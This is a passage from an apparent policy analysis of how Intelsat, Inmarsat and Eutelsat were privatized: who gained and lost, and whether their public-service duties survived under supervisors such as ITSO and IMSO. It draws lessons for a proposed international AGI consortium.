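Much of the evidence suggests that they did. They created New Skies two years before the ORBIT Act and decided in principle to privatize five months before it. Their reasons had more to do with prices, capital and liability than with American demands. No member state voted against the plan in November 2000. The trade-press article *Shark Attack in Space* (Satellite Today, 2003) argues that once the main shareholders had committed, lenders and stock exchanges would have demanded a reasonably competitive company even if Congress had not acted.

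But when the members made those early decisions, they knew what Congress was considering. Bliley had introduced his bill nine months before they created New Skies, and the Senate had passed the bill that became the ORBIT Act three months before the Penang meeting. American diplomats had been pushing privatization for more than five years. PanAmSat told the FCC in 2000 that Intelsat was being forced to privatize, although as a competitor it had an interest in portraying Intelsat as reluctant. The unanimous vote is weaker evidence that the members chose freely than it looks, since a government that disliked the plan had little to gain from opposing the United States alone.

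Intelsat LLC's licence application of January 2000 already gave 1 April 2001 as the target date for privatization, and the Act passed in March 2000 made that date compulsory. Congress may have adopted the members' timetable, or the members may have followed the bill. The members missed the deadline by three and a half months because some countries needed time to pass their own legislation, but the FCC approved the privatization anyway. The members also gave some future orbital registrations to the United Kingdom, despite the Act's instruction that the United States should keep them.

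The members would probably have privatized Intelsat without the ORBIT Act, perhaps a few years later. American pressure influenced the terms more than the decision to privatize. Intelsat expected to sell shares to the public within a year of privatization in any case, but Congress imposed the fixed deadline, the detailed rules on directors and managers, and the ban on new services. Even these terms became negotiable once they got in the way of a sale the owners wanted.

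The United States had this influence because of the size of its market, the FCC's licences and the registration of Intelsat's orbital positions. It did not need many votes, and COMSAT's investment share had fallen from 61% in 1964 to about 22% by 1999. The voting rules in MacAskill's AGI draft would not limit power of this kind. Congress could pass a law that allowed an American contractor to train models, or the consortium to sell its services in the United States, only if the members closed or sold the project in a particular way. A treaty clause against such laws would help only a little, because American courts generally apply a later act of Congress over an earlier treaty.

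Intelsat's reserve choice of the United Kingdom is a more useful precedent. It gave the members an alternative if the American licence terms became unacceptable, though they would still have needed permission to serve American customers. To have a similar option, an AGI consortium would need a contractor and enough data centres outside the United States to keep operating. MacAskill's plan places half the computing power abroad, but the contractors he gives as examples are all within reach of American law.

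## How did Inmarsat and Eutelsat do it differently?

Inmarsat's members turned it into a company in April 1999, more than two years before Intelsat's did. Eutelsat's members transferred their satellites to a company on 2 July 2001, sixteen days before Intelsat's did. Like Intelsat's members, both groups left a residual organization to supervise the new company. Inmarsat's supervisor, the International Mobile Satellite Organization (IMSO), can ask a United Nations agency to withdraw its approval of the company's safety services. Eutelsat's supervisor, Eutelsat IGO (for "intergovernmental organization"), has a seat on the company's board but no vote.

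### Why Inmarsat moved first

Governments set up Inmarsat in 1979 under the auspices of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping. For ten years it was the only global operator of mobile satellite communications, and its Signatories paid for new satellites without much complaint. Sagar, who was the consortium's senior attorney, writes in *The Privatization of Inmarsat* (1998) that doubts about the structure began around 1990 as competition approached.

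Inmarsat wanted to offer handheld satellite phones, as did the private ventures Iridium and Globalstar, but some Signatories refused to pay for the project. The rules required each Signatory to contribute in proportion to its investment share, with unlimited liability if the project failed, and Inmarsat could not raise the money from outside investors. Signatories that mainly served ships had little interest in phones for use on land. Others objected that the new service would benefit from Inmarsat's tax exemptions and legal immunities.

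In 1994 the members agreed to put the project into a separate private company, later called ICO Global Communications. Inmarsat kept only a minority stake and would have to compete with ICO for some customers. Two years later its Council turned down a satellite navigation service because many Signatories would not invest any more under the existing structure. So Inmarsat's members restructured it early largely because they no longer agreed to finance its growth. An AGI consortium's members could reach that point sooner if each training run cost several times as much as the last and members who doubted the next run still had to pay for it.

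Inmarsat's members considered three alternatives to an ordinary company. They could leave Inmarsat as it was and add a subsidiary for new services, reform its finances and voting, or create a corporation by treaty, with shares and limited liability but not based on any national company law. The third option would have met many of the financial demands, but lawyers doubted that courts in countries outside the treaty would respect the limit on liability, and the Signatories would not take the risk. Governments that owned an AGI developer directly would have the same problem, possibly with much larger claims against them.

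Rich countries with large investments mostly wanted the organization to become a company. A more mixed group, including many developing countries, preferred to keep the intergovernmental structure, in which each state had an equal say in the Assembly, because they feared that a company run for profit might stop serving them. In 1997 the Council was deadlocked for six months, partly over whether the company should have to list its shares on a stock exchange.

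The compromise gave something to most of them. The board would have up to fifteen directors, three of them from smaller shareholders or developing countries. No investor could hold more than 15% of the shares, although the American Signatory could keep its 22% for the time being. The company would aim to sell shares to the public within about two years. For five years it had to sell capacity to the Signatories' own earth stations at steadily falling prices, and could not compete with them. Sagar thought this last promise might hold the company back, but the earth station operators would not have agreed to the change without it.

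As with Intelsat, the transfer to a company came before the treaty amendments were ratified. In September 1998 Inmarsat's Assembly decided, without a vote, to apply them provisionally. Inmarsat had 86 member states when the company took over on 15 April 1999, according to IMSO's *Today marks the 25th anniversary of a pivotal moment in maritime history* (2024). By the end of 2003 the former consortium's assets were entirely privately owned, IMSO writes.

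### Securing the distress calls

Ships in distress depended on Inmarsat, whose satellites carried alerts for the Global Maritime Distress and Safety System (GMDSS), the IMO's arrangements for distress calls, rescue coordination and safety warnings. The main treaty on safety at sea named the Inmarsat system as meeting the requirements. No member questioned that the company would have to continue this service. The members also wanted it to treat users equally, serve every area that needed mobile satellite communications, operate for peaceful purposes and compete fairly. The contents page of IMSO's *French Text of the Public Services Agreement* (2024) lists the same five duties in the 1999 contract.

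IMSO had two ways to protect the public duties. It held a special share in the holding company, which let it veto changes to the parts of the company's constitution that dealt with those duties. It could also enforce the Public Services Agreement under English law by asking a court to order the company to perform. The company had to pay IMSO £300,000 a year at first and provide another £100,000 for enforcement costs. But the company could end the agreement once the IMO allowed competing systems to provide the distress service. The public duties other than maritime safety were therefore least secure in the long run, since competition at sea does not guarantee service to a remote village.

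Inmarsat has since gained competitors. Iridium signed its own Public Services Agreement with IMSO, which now also oversees the Chinese system BeiDou. IMSO's *Reference Public Service Agreement* (2026) is a standard contract for any provider whose service the IMO recognizes. A duty that began with one privatized consortium is now a condition that other firms must accept to provide the same service.

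On 9 September 2025, IMSO and Inmarsat replaced their 1999 contract with one based on the common model. Under IMSO's *Public Services Agreement* (2025), Inmarsat must give three years' notice before changing or dropping a recognized service and five years' notice before ending all such services. Either step also needs IMSO's written confirmation and the IMO's endorsement. Inmarsat originally had the right to leave once a competitor appeared, so the new terms bind it much more firmly.

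If the company falls short, IMSO first tries to settle the matter informally. It then sends a warning letter, followed by a formal letter of non-compliance that sets a deadline. If the company misses the deadline, IMSO must recommend whether the IMO should attach conditions to, suspend or withdraw its recognition of the service. The IMO's decision is final. Both letters are confidential, so shipowners might not learn of a problem until late in the process.

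The IMO would have found it hard to threaten to withdraw its approval when Inmarsat was the only provider, because withdrawal would have cut ships off from the service the threat was meant to protect. With three providers the threat is more believable, although ships with Inmarsat equipment would still need time to switch. The approval also matters commercially, since a company that loses it can no longer sell its service as part of the GMDSS. If governments sold an AGI project, they would probably have to create a similar approval requirement, for example by allowing hospitals and power companies to buy only from certified providers.

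IMSO's Assembly sets the budget for this work and divides it among the providers by a formula. Each provider pays a fixed annual fee, and if one becomes insolvent, IMSO relies on the others for the money. The 2025 contract also makes Inmarsat pay the costs of any arbitration, including any of IMSO's legal fees that the arbitrator finds reasonable. An overseer funded this way has less reason to avoid a dispute than one that must negotiate its income each year with the company it may have to challenge.

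The new contract, however, spells out only the maritime safety duty. The other four duties survive at most indirectly, through a clause requiring the company to provide the maritime safety service in accordance with the IMSO treaty. The contract also has no reference to the special share. IMSO must still consent in writing to changes to certain named articles of the two Inmarsat companies, but this right comes from the contract and ends with it.

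### Viasat's purchase

The American company Viasat bought Inmarsat in 2023. The Public Services Agreement binds Inmarsat's English operating company and a holding company above it, so a sale of the whole group leaves the same companies responsible for distress calls. IMSO's *All News* lists tests of Inmarsat's backup arrangements in June 2023, twice in 2024 and in May 2025. Viasat and Inmarsat reaffirmed their commitment to the distress service on the day of the new contract, and in January 2026 IMSO confirmed that safety services remained available. IMSO has also grown, and Haiti became its 112th member in December 2025.

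On this evidence, the maritime duty survived the takeover well. But Viasat is not a party to the 2025 agreement. The English holding company promises to do what is within its powers to make the operating company perform, but Viasat, as their parent, can still decide how much money either company has. The agreement also lets Inmarsat transfer its obligations in a merger or takeover without IMSO's approval. The buyer would have to keep the service going, but IMSO could not reject a buyer it distrusted. This may be acceptable for distress calls, which two other systems can also carry, but much less so for an AI model that the wrong owner could misuse.

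### Eutelsat and European competition law

Seventeen European countries created Eutelsat in 1977. Its successor body, EUTELSAT IGO, attributes the 1999 decision to restructure to growing competition in a deregulated market, which required more flexibility than the organization had. According to Sagar, the European Commission also had a general policy of pressing the satellite consortia to open up access to their satellites and give up tax exemptions and other advantages. The Commission cleared Inmarsat's restructuring but said it might reexamine it if the company did not sell shares to the public within three years.

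Eutelsat was probably more exposed to this pressure than Inmarsat, since its main market was in Europe. The Commission, like the US Congress in Intelsat's case, controlled access to a market the consortium could not do without. But Eutelsat's members faced competition rules that applied to European businesses generally, whereas Congress wrote the ORBIT Act for particular satellite organizations. General rules are easier for a consortium to anticipate, and harder for one member to rewrite during a negotiation.

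The members built this pressure into the new structure. The amended treaty, printed in Tractatenblad's *Verdrag tot oprichting van de Europese Organisatie voor Telecommunicatiesatellieten „EUTELSAT"* (2000), the Dutch treaty series, sets out four Basic Principles for the company:

- It has public and universal service obligations, which cover links to the public telephone network and the provision of audiovisual services under national rules and international agreements.
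- It must seek to serve all areas of the member states that need communications, "on an economic basis".
- It must treat users equitably, "subject to commercial flexibility".
- It must obey the law on fair competition.

The last of these adds little to the company's existing obligations as a French business, and the two qualifications leave the company considerable discretion. A Eutelsat manager could decline to serve a remote valley because it was uneconomic, but an Inmarsat manager could not refuse a distress call on that ground, because the company must carry distress calls at all times. The duties themselves partly explain why some supervisors can do their job better than others, since it is much easier to check whether an alert got through than whether a price was equitable.

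Eutelsat IGO also kept the rights to radio frequencies and orbital positions that its members held collectively before 2001. Most of the company's satellites depend on these rights, but they give Eutelsat IGO only limited leverage, because its own treaty requires it to ensure that they continue, and withdrawing them would disrupt services in the member states. Two thirds of the members can vote to end Eutelsat IGO, but while any of the frequency rights last, they also need the agreement of the company it supervises.

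### A seat without a vote

Eutelsat IGO gained its place inside the company later. In 2004 its members asked its Executive Secretary to negotiate new ways of supervising Eutelsat, and in 2005 the Executive Secretary gained the right to attend board meetings as a *censeur*, a non-voting observer. The group listed a holding company on the Paris stock exchange that December, which meant decisions could move to a board where Eutelsat IGO had no seat. Within months, the members and the company agreed to give it one there too, according to EUTELSAT IGO's *Assembly of Parties to the Amended EUTELSAT Convention* (2024).

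These were the second and third amendments to the Arrangement, the contract between the organization and the company. The first and fourth dealt with funding, which the company provides up to an agreed ceiling. By October 2025 the two sides had amended the Arrangement seven times, according to the *Chairman Document Combining All Terms of Reference* (2025) of the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (ITSO), Intelsat's residual organization. ITSO attributes the number of amendments to Eutelsat's good relations with its supervisor. The company had to consent to every change, so the method works only while both sides are willing to use it.

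As an observer on Eutelsat's board, the Executive Secretary of Eutelsat IGO receives the same papers as the directors and may speak on any item. This gives Eutelsat IGO earlier warning than an annual report would. But Eutelsat's articles of association (2025) let the board exclude him from discussions of Eutelsat IGO or its agreements with the company, which is when Eutelsat IGO's members would most want him present. He also needs permission from the company's leadership to pass confidential information to anyone outside the board, apparently including the governments he represents.

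The three designs compare as follows.

| | Intelsat | Inmarsat | Eutelsat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public duty | Global coverage and connectivity, with non-discriminatory access | Maritime distress and safety service at all times; four wider duties in the 1999 contract | Four Basic Principles, two of them with commercial qualifications |
| Who enforces it | ITSO, through arbitration | IMSO supervises; the IMO decides on recognition | Eutelsat IGO |
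| How the enforcer is paid | The company and ITSO negotiate the amount | The Assembly sets a budget and the providers share it | The company pays, up to an agreed ceiling |
| Rights inside the company | None through ownership; US law barred ITSO from holding shares | Special share with a veto in 1999; consent to changes in named articles under the 2025 contract | Observer seats on two boards, without a vote |
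| Can the duty pass to other firms? | Yes, since 2017, if they take over the old frequencies in certain cases | Yes; Iridium and BeiDou have it already | The treaty places it only on Eutelsat S.A. |

Inmarsat's members did best at securing the most important duty, partly because a UN agency already set safety rules for ships and partly because they concentrated on one service that everyone agreed was essential. The heads of the three supervisory bodies pointed to their different funding and powers in a joint statement that ITSO (2025) published in December.

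### OneWeb and the French state

In 2007, Eutelsat IGO's members noted that existing agreements would require Eutelsat's two new major shareholders to honour the company's obligations. Eutelsat's 2023 merger with OneWeb raised a different difficulty. OneWeb's large network of low-orbit satellites was built long after 2001, so it presumably does not depend on the frequency rights that Eutelsat IGO holds.

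That part of the business is growing. Low-orbit services brought in €70.9 million of the group's €286 million revenue between July and September 2026, or about a quarter, up from 18% a year earlier, according to Eutelsat's *First Quarter 2026-27 Revenues*. Revenue from video fell by almost a fifth. Eutelsat IGO can still follow the whole group through its observer seat on the parent company's board, but its treaty names only Eutelsat S.A., and the assets it was set up to protect may matter less each year. An AI company could outgrow its public duties much faster if they applied only to the models it had bought from a consortium and not to their successors.

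The French state now has far stronger rights than the 49 member states of Eutelsat IGO combined. It invested in the group in 2025, and on 22 December Eutelsat S.A. issued it one preferred share with a face value of €0.65. The share entitles France to propose two directors, who must make up at least a third of the board, and an observer of its own. Unlike the Executive Secretary, this observer may report confidential information back to the government.

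France can also veto decisions that go against the opinion of a security committee. The committee examines plans to sell sensitive activities or to move satellite control centres or important intellectual property outside the European Union. If the company merges, France must receive equivalent rights or give its approval. IMSO has no comparable power over a sale of Inmarsat.

France is also a large customer. In June 2026 Eutelsat (2026) announced the first contract under a €1 billion agreement with the French armed forces ministry. In November its shareholders ratified a further agreement with the state to protect strategic assets, according to a summary of the meeting.

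Some of these rights may also benefit other European governments, which would suffer if control of the satellites left the Union. But France can use the veto for its own reasons, and Eutelsat IGO cannot overrule it. If the members of an AGI consortium negotiated a limit on American votes and later sold the project to a company in the United States, the US government could regain control through one special share. A sale agreement could forbid that or give the other governments matching rights, but Eutelsat's treaty does neither.

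### The consortium that stayed intergovernmental

The Soviet Union and its allies founded their own consortium, Intersputnik, by an agreement of November 1971. In 2026 it still describes itself as an intergovernmental organization, with members in Asia, Africa, the Middle East, Europe and Latin America. Intersputnik (2025) told a UN committee that its task is to help countries cooperate in designing, developing and operating a satellite communication system. It signed a cooperation agreement with Eutelsat IGO in 2019, and each now attends the other's main meetings as an observer, according to EUTELSAT IGO.

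Intersputnik's survival means that competition did not force every satellite consortium to become a company. It is weak evidence that Inmarsat could have stayed a consortium, because Inmarsat's members had already refused to pay for the new services it needed to keep up with its rivals.

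## Who gained and who lost from the satellite privatizations?

Intelsat's former Signatories and its first private equity owners gained from privatization, while later owners and lenders probably lost billions of dollars. The member states received no shares as states, although the company kept using orbital positions and frequencies that the United States had registered on their behalf. It is harder to tell whether the poor countries that relied on Intelsat gained or lost, because nobody seems to have published what they paid before and after 2001. Less financial information is available for Inmarsat and Eutelsat.

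### What the Signatories got in 2005

Zeus Holdings paid Intelsat's shareholders $18.75 a share in the 2005 sale, or only about $3 billion of the $5 billion price, according to Intelsat. The rest was debt that Intelsat already owed.

Lockheed Martin, which had bought COMSAT in 2000, was the largest seller. FlightGlobal put Lockheed's stake at 24%, which would have brought in about $720 million. COMSAT received 21.8% in 2001, and a stake of that size would have brought in about $650 million. Neither figure shows whether Lockheed made a profit, because it had bought all of COMSAT, including businesses unrelated to Intelsat. France Telecom and India's VSNL each owned a stake of around 5%, worth about $150 million apiece.

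Most Signatories received far less. One that had held the minimum investment share of 0.05% would have received about $1.5 million. The 80 government agencies among the Signatories held about 30% of the equity in 2000, so together they would have received roughly $900 million if they kept all their shares. Some former Signatories had probably sold shares earlier, since their combined holding had shrunk by about a tenth by May 2004.

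The price looks reasonable for the time. The Christian Science Monitor's *Business & Finance* lists two other satellite sales from 2004, New Skies for just under $1 billion and PanAmSat for $3.4 billion. The Signatories also no longer had unlimited liability, and because they took cash, they had no stake in what happened next.

### Four changes of owner

Intelsat changed hands four times in the twenty years after the Signatories sold it or agreed to sell it.

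| Date | New owners | Price of the shares | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2005 | Apax, Apollo, Madison Dearborn and Permira | About $3.0 billion | About $2 billion stayed with the company |
| February 2008 | Investors led by BC Partners and Silver Lake | Valued at about $5.0 billion | An Intelsat subsidiary took on about $5.0 billion of loans for the purchase and for refinancing |
| February 2022 | Former creditors | They received shares in place of debt | Fell from about $16 billion to about $7 billion |
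| July 2025 | SES, a satellite operator from Luxembourg | $3.1 billion, or $2.6 billion after agreed deductions, plus rights to future spectrum money | SES redeemed $3 billion of Intelsat's notes |

The first private owners began taking money out almost at once. A week after the 2005 purchase, Intelsat planned to borrow about $300 million, mainly to buy back preferred shares from the investors behind Zeus, as reported in Via Satellite's *Intelsat Announces Proposed New Debt Issuance* (2005). In August Intelsat agreed to buy its old rival PanAmSat for about $3.2 billion in cash and to refinance or take over about $3.2 billion of PanAmSat's debt, according to Simpson Thacher (2005), the law firm that advised PanAmSat. Banks promised to lend the full purchase price.

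Intelsat's annual loss grew from $38.7 million in 2004 to $325.3 million in 2005, even though revenue rose 12%. Via Satellite's *Intelsat Loss Grows In 2005; Focusing On Panamsat Deal* (2006) attributes the larger loss to higher operating expenses. But earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization rose $79.7 million, so the extra loss must have come from items this measure excludes, probably including interest on the new debt.

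The four firms sold all their shares in 2008, in a deal that valued Intelsat's equity at $2 billion more than they had paid. Their return on their own money was probably much higher than that suggests, since private equity firms usually borrow much of the purchase price.

The next owners were less fortunate. They had commitments of $1.1 billion in equity and about $5.11 billion in debt, according to a filing by Intelsat. When the purchase closed, Intelsat (2008) announced that its subsidiary in Bermuda had assumed two loans, of $2.805 billion and $2.155 billion. The borrower could add interest on the second loan to the balance instead of paying it in cash. Some of the money replaced older debt, so Intelsat's total debt did not rise by the full $5 billion, but the company now owed much of the cost of its own purchase.

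Intelsat filed for bankruptcy protection on 13 May 2020. Its 2020 annual report, *Form 10-K*, attributes the filing mainly to the pandemic, the need for more financing to service its debts, and the cost of clearing radio spectrum, which it had to pay before being reimbursed. By the end of June, outside investors' shares were worth about $50 million. BC Partners and Silver Lake would have lost nearly everything they still had in the company, though they may have recovered some money earlier.

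Intelsat's lenders gave up about $9 billion of debt in its bankruptcy, and a group of them became the owners. SES later paid $2.6 billion to $3.1 billion for the shares, depending on how one treats the agreed deductions, and the rights to future spectrum money were worth about another $0.8 billion in June 2026. If the lenders had exchanged all $9 billion for shares, they would have recovered around 40 cents on the dollar. This average is rough because it ignores the interest they had already collected, and because some of the funds that held the debt had probably bought it cheaply from the original lenders.

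Debt is the effect we can most confidently attribute to privatization. Private owners with limited liability could borrow far more than the Signatories had dared to, and leave lenders with much of the risk. But Intelsat's business was also shrinking. When SES and Intelsat announced their deal in April 2024, Intelsat's chief executive, David Wajsgras, said the company had just reversed ten years of decline. With less debt, Intelsat would have faced the same competition but could probably have avoided bankruptcy.

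The two companies valued Intelsat at $5.0 billion in 2024, including debt. That was the same as in 2005, before adjusting for inflation, even though Intelsat had since agreed to buy PanAmSat for more than $6 billion, also including debt.

### The spectrum payments

The spectrum is the C-band, a range of frequencies around 4 gigahertz that satellites use to send television programmes to broadcasters and cable companies. Mobile phone companies wanted it for 5G networks. In 2020 the FCC ordered satellite operators to clear part of the band in the United States, and offered them reimbursement for their costs and bonuses for clearing it early.

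Intelsat's bonus was $4.87 billion, paid in two stages, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Accelerated relocation payment*. This was about $1.9 billion more than Zeus had paid for all of Intelsat's shares. SES's bonus was $3.97 billion and Eutelsat's was $507 million. Via Satellite's *FCC Approves a New C-Band Auction* (2026) reports that the operators received $9.7 billion altogether.

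Most of Intelsat's money probably went to its creditors, as repayment or through the shares they now owned. Intelsat's long-term debt had fallen from about $7 billion to about $3 billion by the time SES bought the company.

The buyer and the sellers knew in 2024 that the FCC might clear more of the band, but they didn't know when or for how much, so they agreed on a contingent value right, a promise to pay the sellers later if a particular event happens. According to Intelsat, its former shareholders receive 42.5% of the proceeds if the combined company makes money from giving up more C-band spectrum within seven and a half years of the purchase. Those are the shareholders of 2025, mostly former creditors, not the telephone companies that owned Intelsat in 2001. The right covers up to 100 megahertz between 3.98 and 4.2 gigahertz, according to Law Insider's *Contingent Value Rights Agreement*.

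The event came quickly, in July 2026, when the FCC decided to clear another 160 megahertz and to pay the operators $6.3 billion if they finish on time. SES would receive $4.373 billion at the first deadline, in December 2030, and $1.23 billion at the second, in June 2031, according to Advanced Television's *FCC explains C-band incentives* (2026). The right lasts until January 2033, so it should still be in force when the money is due.

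If SES's payments were spread evenly over the 160 megahertz, the former shareholders' portion would be

$5.6 billion × (100 ÷ 160) × 42.5% ≈ $1.5 billion,

before taxes and other deductions. SES's *Interim condensed consolidated financial statements* (2026) valued the right at only $797 million on 30 June. Tax, a wait of more than four years and the risk of missing a deadline probably explain most of the difference. SES must launch seven new satellites to clear the spectrum, its chief executive told analysts. SES (2026) plans to use what is left after paying the former shareholders to reduce its debt first, and then to put at least half of any further exceptional income towards shareholder returns.

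### What did the member states receive?

None of this money was owed to the member states as a body. The Signatories received all the shares representing the states' participation, and ITSO, the residual organization, could own none. Governments that still owned their national telephone companies when Intelsat was sold in 2005 benefited as investors. Those that had already privatized them received nothing from the sale, even though their membership had helped secure the consortium's orbital positions.

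The member states lost less than the $4.87 billion that the FCC paid Intelsat to stop using frequencies in the United States. Intelsat depended on American licences there, and it built much of its American business after privatization, by buying Loral's satellites in 2004 and then PanAmSat. The member states might have a claim to some of the value, since the company began with positions and customers inherited from them, but nobody appears to have worked out how much.

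The states got promises about service, supervised by ITSO, instead of money. In 2024 ITSO complained to the FCC that Intelsat had not given it enough funding in recent years, according to Communications Daily's *SES/Intelsat Deal Sees Suggestions of C-Band Conditions* (2024). Giving ITSO a small fixed percentage of spectrum income would have avoided that problem. At 1%, the first round of payments alone would have yielded nearly $49 million.

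### Rivals and large customers

Privatization ended Intelsat's tax exemptions and legal immunities, as its competitors had asked. Shareholders in one of those competitors, PanAmSat, gained even more when Intelsat bought the company. PanAmSat sold shares to the public at $18 in March 2005, and five months later Intelsat agreed to pay $25 a share, or 39% more. Private investors were also interested in the other former consortia. Apax and Permira paid $1.54 billion for control of Inmarsat in December 2003, before joining the group that bought Intelsat.

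Large customers, such as broadcasters and telephone companies, had already gained more choice from rival satellites and undersea cables before privatization, and most of that gain would have happened without privatization. Mergers after privatization then reduced that choice. SES bought GE Americom in 2001, New Skies in 2006 and Intelsat, which included PanAmSat, in 2025. All four acquired companies had taken part in the arguments over Intelsat's privatization in 2000.

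NCTA, the trade association for American cable companies, told the FCC in 2024 that its members could not simply switch to fibre, as SES and Intelsat had suggested, and asked the commission to protect the quality of their service. Eutelsat, which competes with SES and Intelsat, said that each controlled just under half of the satellite distribution of video in the United States. Eutelsat had reason to stress the point, but if its figures are right, the merger of the two left cable companies with very little choice of satellite supplier. Congress had wanted the ORBIT Act to make the market more competitive, but in this part of the market the benefits for customers lasted about twenty years at most.

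The mergers were partly a response to new competition from outside the old industry, including large networks of low-orbit satellites. Customers who mainly need internet access may therefore have more choice than in 2001, though those who distribute television by satellite have less.

### Prices and service in poor countries

In 2000, many developing countries feared that a private Intelsat would raise their prices or stop serving them. Katkin found that in 2005 the company still served every country and territory and had signed contracts to maintain or expand service to "lifeline" countries, which had no other international carrier. It was also legally required to charge developing countries no more than they had paid before privatization. Katkin concluded that the danger to worldwide service was remote.

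This is good evidence of continuity over the first four years, but weak evidence on whether poor countries got a fair price. A ceiling set at the old price protects customers from increases but doesn't make the company pass on later savings. Suppose a circuit cost $100 in 2001 and prices then fell by 10% a year on competitive routes. After ten years it would cost about $35 on those routes, but a company could still charge $100 on a remote one without breaking the ceiling.

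The old treaty's uniform prices had subsidized remote routes, though competition was already reducing that subsidy before 2001. Countries that qualified for a lifeline contract had some protection when the subsidy ended. Katkin also discusses the concern that strict conditions might exclude lower-middle-income countries that were poorly served but not quite poor enough to qualify. These countries may have been the most exposed, though there are no published prices to confirm it.

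Even good price data would be hard to interpret, because new undersea cables could also lower prices. Kenya, for example, got its first undersea fibre links in 2009, so a fall in Kenyan prices after that would be weak evidence about the effect of privatizing Intelsat. A useful comparison would follow countries that had no cable for the whole period and compare Intelsat's prices there with those of rival satellites on similar routes. It would also need to cover quality, because a company can keep its price constant while delaying repairs or leaving an ageing satellite in place. Without such a comparison, no one can show whether privatization harmed or helped poor countries.

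### Assets that nobody has priced

The 2005 share price could not have included the spectrum payments that the FCC would offer fifteen years later. Their value came from a change in American policy, so even a careful audit of Intelsat's satellites and contracts would not have revealed it.

An AGI consortium could own several assets of this kind. Records of failed experiments might be valuable to whoever designs the next model. If governments sold the project to a company and kept the treaty's limit on training in force for everyone else, the permission to train models above that limit could be worth more than any existing model. Intelsat's formula for paying departing members, which started from the original cost of its assets, would give that permission no value.

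A contingent value right is one way to share such gains, but it can expire before they arrive. If the Signatories had negotiated the same seven-and-a-half-year right when they sold in January 2005, it would have expired in July 2012, nearly eight years before the FCC's first order. AI may develop quickly enough for a shorter period to cover most unexpected gains. Nobody has tried this with an AI project, so any choice of length would be a guess.

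Selling was also a reasonable decision for the Signatories. If they had invested their $3 billion at 5% a year, it would have grown to about $8 billion by 2025, roughly twice what Intelsat's last owners got for the shares, even counting the spectrum rights. BC Partners and Silver Lake paid too much. An early price for an AGI project could be too high or too low, and by a wider margin, because its buyers would not have the decades of revenue that buyers of a satellite company can study.

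## Which public duties survived, and were they kept?

The member states gave up Intelsat's satellites in 2001 in return for promises about service. As of late 2026, Intelsat must still serve the whole world without discrimination, and it appears to do so. The contracts that protected prices for poor countries ran out in 2019. That year Intelsat sharply cut its payments to ITSO, the organization left to supervise it. Intelsat went bankrupt before an arbitrator could rule on the dispute over the cut.

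### The promises of 2001

The amended treaty sets out three Core Principles, which ITSO still gives as its purpose. Intelsat must maintain global coverage and connectivity, so that its signals reach every region and the regions can communicate with one another. It must serve its "lifeline" customers, those in the countries that depend on it most. It must also give users non-discriminatory access to its system.

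A treaty binds only states, so the members also needed a contract with Intelsat, called the Public Services Agreement. Intelsat agreed to honour the three principles and to give ITSO enough information to check its compliance. After the first twelve years, Intelsat also had to pay ITSO's running costs, at a level the heads of the two bodies would negotiate in good faith. Disputes they could not settle would go to arbitration. The agreement lasts as long as the treaty, and Intelsat has no right to end it but faces no set penalty for breaking it.

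According to ITSO, Conny Kullman signed the agreement for both sides, as Director General of the intergovernmental organization, a post he gave up moments later, and as chief executive of the company. His dual role mattered less than it might seem, because the 143 member governments had settled the text among themselves, without either party negotiating it. But ITSO's first head, Ahmed Toumi, took over only after the signing, so nobody who would have to enforce the agreement signed it. That may help explain why it is vague about money and information, the two things a supervisor needs most.

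The lifeline contracts were more precise. Katkin counted 110 countries and other places that qualified for one in 2005. Of these, 69 qualified because they were poor or had few telephone lines, and 41 because no other carrier served them. The contracts capped prices and also tied them to an index. Toumi said in 2004 that under certain conditions the index guaranteed these customers market prices, so they may have benefited somewhat as prices fell elsewhere. He added that ITSO and the company took several months of "painstaking discussions" to agree on how to calculate the index.

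### Coverage without contracts

The last lifeline contracts expired in 2019, as the FCC noted when it approved SES's takeover of Intelsat in 2025. They had reached the end of their term, so this was apparently not a breach. The treaty still obliges Intelsat to serve lifeline customers, but no contract now fixes what they pay, so a poor country that still relies on satellites has to negotiate the price like any other customer. ITSO's *DG Contribution on Updates to the Recommendations from the Working Group* (2025) recommends "appropriate measures" to keep the service going, without naming any.

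The wider duties have been easier to keep because they cost the company little. Three satellites in geostationary orbit can cover nearly the whole planet, and Intelsat has had far more since 2001. Many remote countries lie under the same satellites as rich ones. Katkin reports that in 1997–98, little-used "thin" routes brought in only $19 million of the $263 million that Intelsat services earned on routes to and from the United States, so even a steep discount on thin routes would hardly have hurt the company.

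ITSO's complaints in 2025 and 2026 concern money and information, not countries losing service. That is mildly reassuring, but ITSO had not been getting the data it needed to check whether any country had lost service.

A promise of global coverage does not guarantee any particular satellite. ITSO reported that Intelsat 33e lost all power on 19 October 2024 and that every customer using it lost service. Nobody would call that accident a breach. A decision not to replace an ageing satellite would be harder to judge, and France may soon face one. According to Belzamine, in *Télécommunications : la France défend le maintien de la couverture satellitaire mondiale*, France warned in October 2026 about the future of Intelsat 18 after December of this year. Its overseas territories rely on that satellite. If they lost it, SES might still be able to argue that its system as a whole covered the globe.

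### How ITSO lost its income

The treaty guaranteed ITSO's existence only until July 2013, twelve years after the transfer. From then on, two thirds of the members who voted could close it. Katkin predicted in 2005 that the members would keep it, because just half of the lifeline countries could block a closure and membership cost governments nothing. They did keep it, and their thirty-fifth Assembly decided that Intelsat's public duties mattered as much as they had in 2001 and that someone had to uphold them.

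He also expected Intelsat to pay ITSO's modest costs after 2013, and it did so for six years. For the first twelve years, ITSO had paid its costs from a fund that the members set aside at privatization and that Intelsat could not touch. After that, ITSO's income depended on the company it supervised. The figures in the table come from ITSO's *Informe de la Directora General sobre el Convenio de Financiamiento* (2026), by its current Director General, Renata Brazil-David.

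| Period | Source of the money | Amount a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–2012 | Fund set aside at privatization | $1.3 million in 2001, then rising |
| 2013–2019 | Two three-year agreements with Intelsat | About $1.8 million by 2019 |
| Fiscal 2026, as agreed in July 2025 | One-year agreement with Intelsat | $999,000, including $149,000 for the Assembly |
| Fiscal 2026–2028, as agreed in December 2025 | Three-year agreement with SES | $1.2 million |

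In July 2019 Intelsat cut the payment on its own initiative, and late that year ITSO began arbitration. ITSO paid for the case from a contingency fund, which the Public Services Agreement required Intelsat to top up once, to about $620,000. The arbitration used up the fund and stopped without a decision when Intelsat filed for bankruptcy in May 2020.

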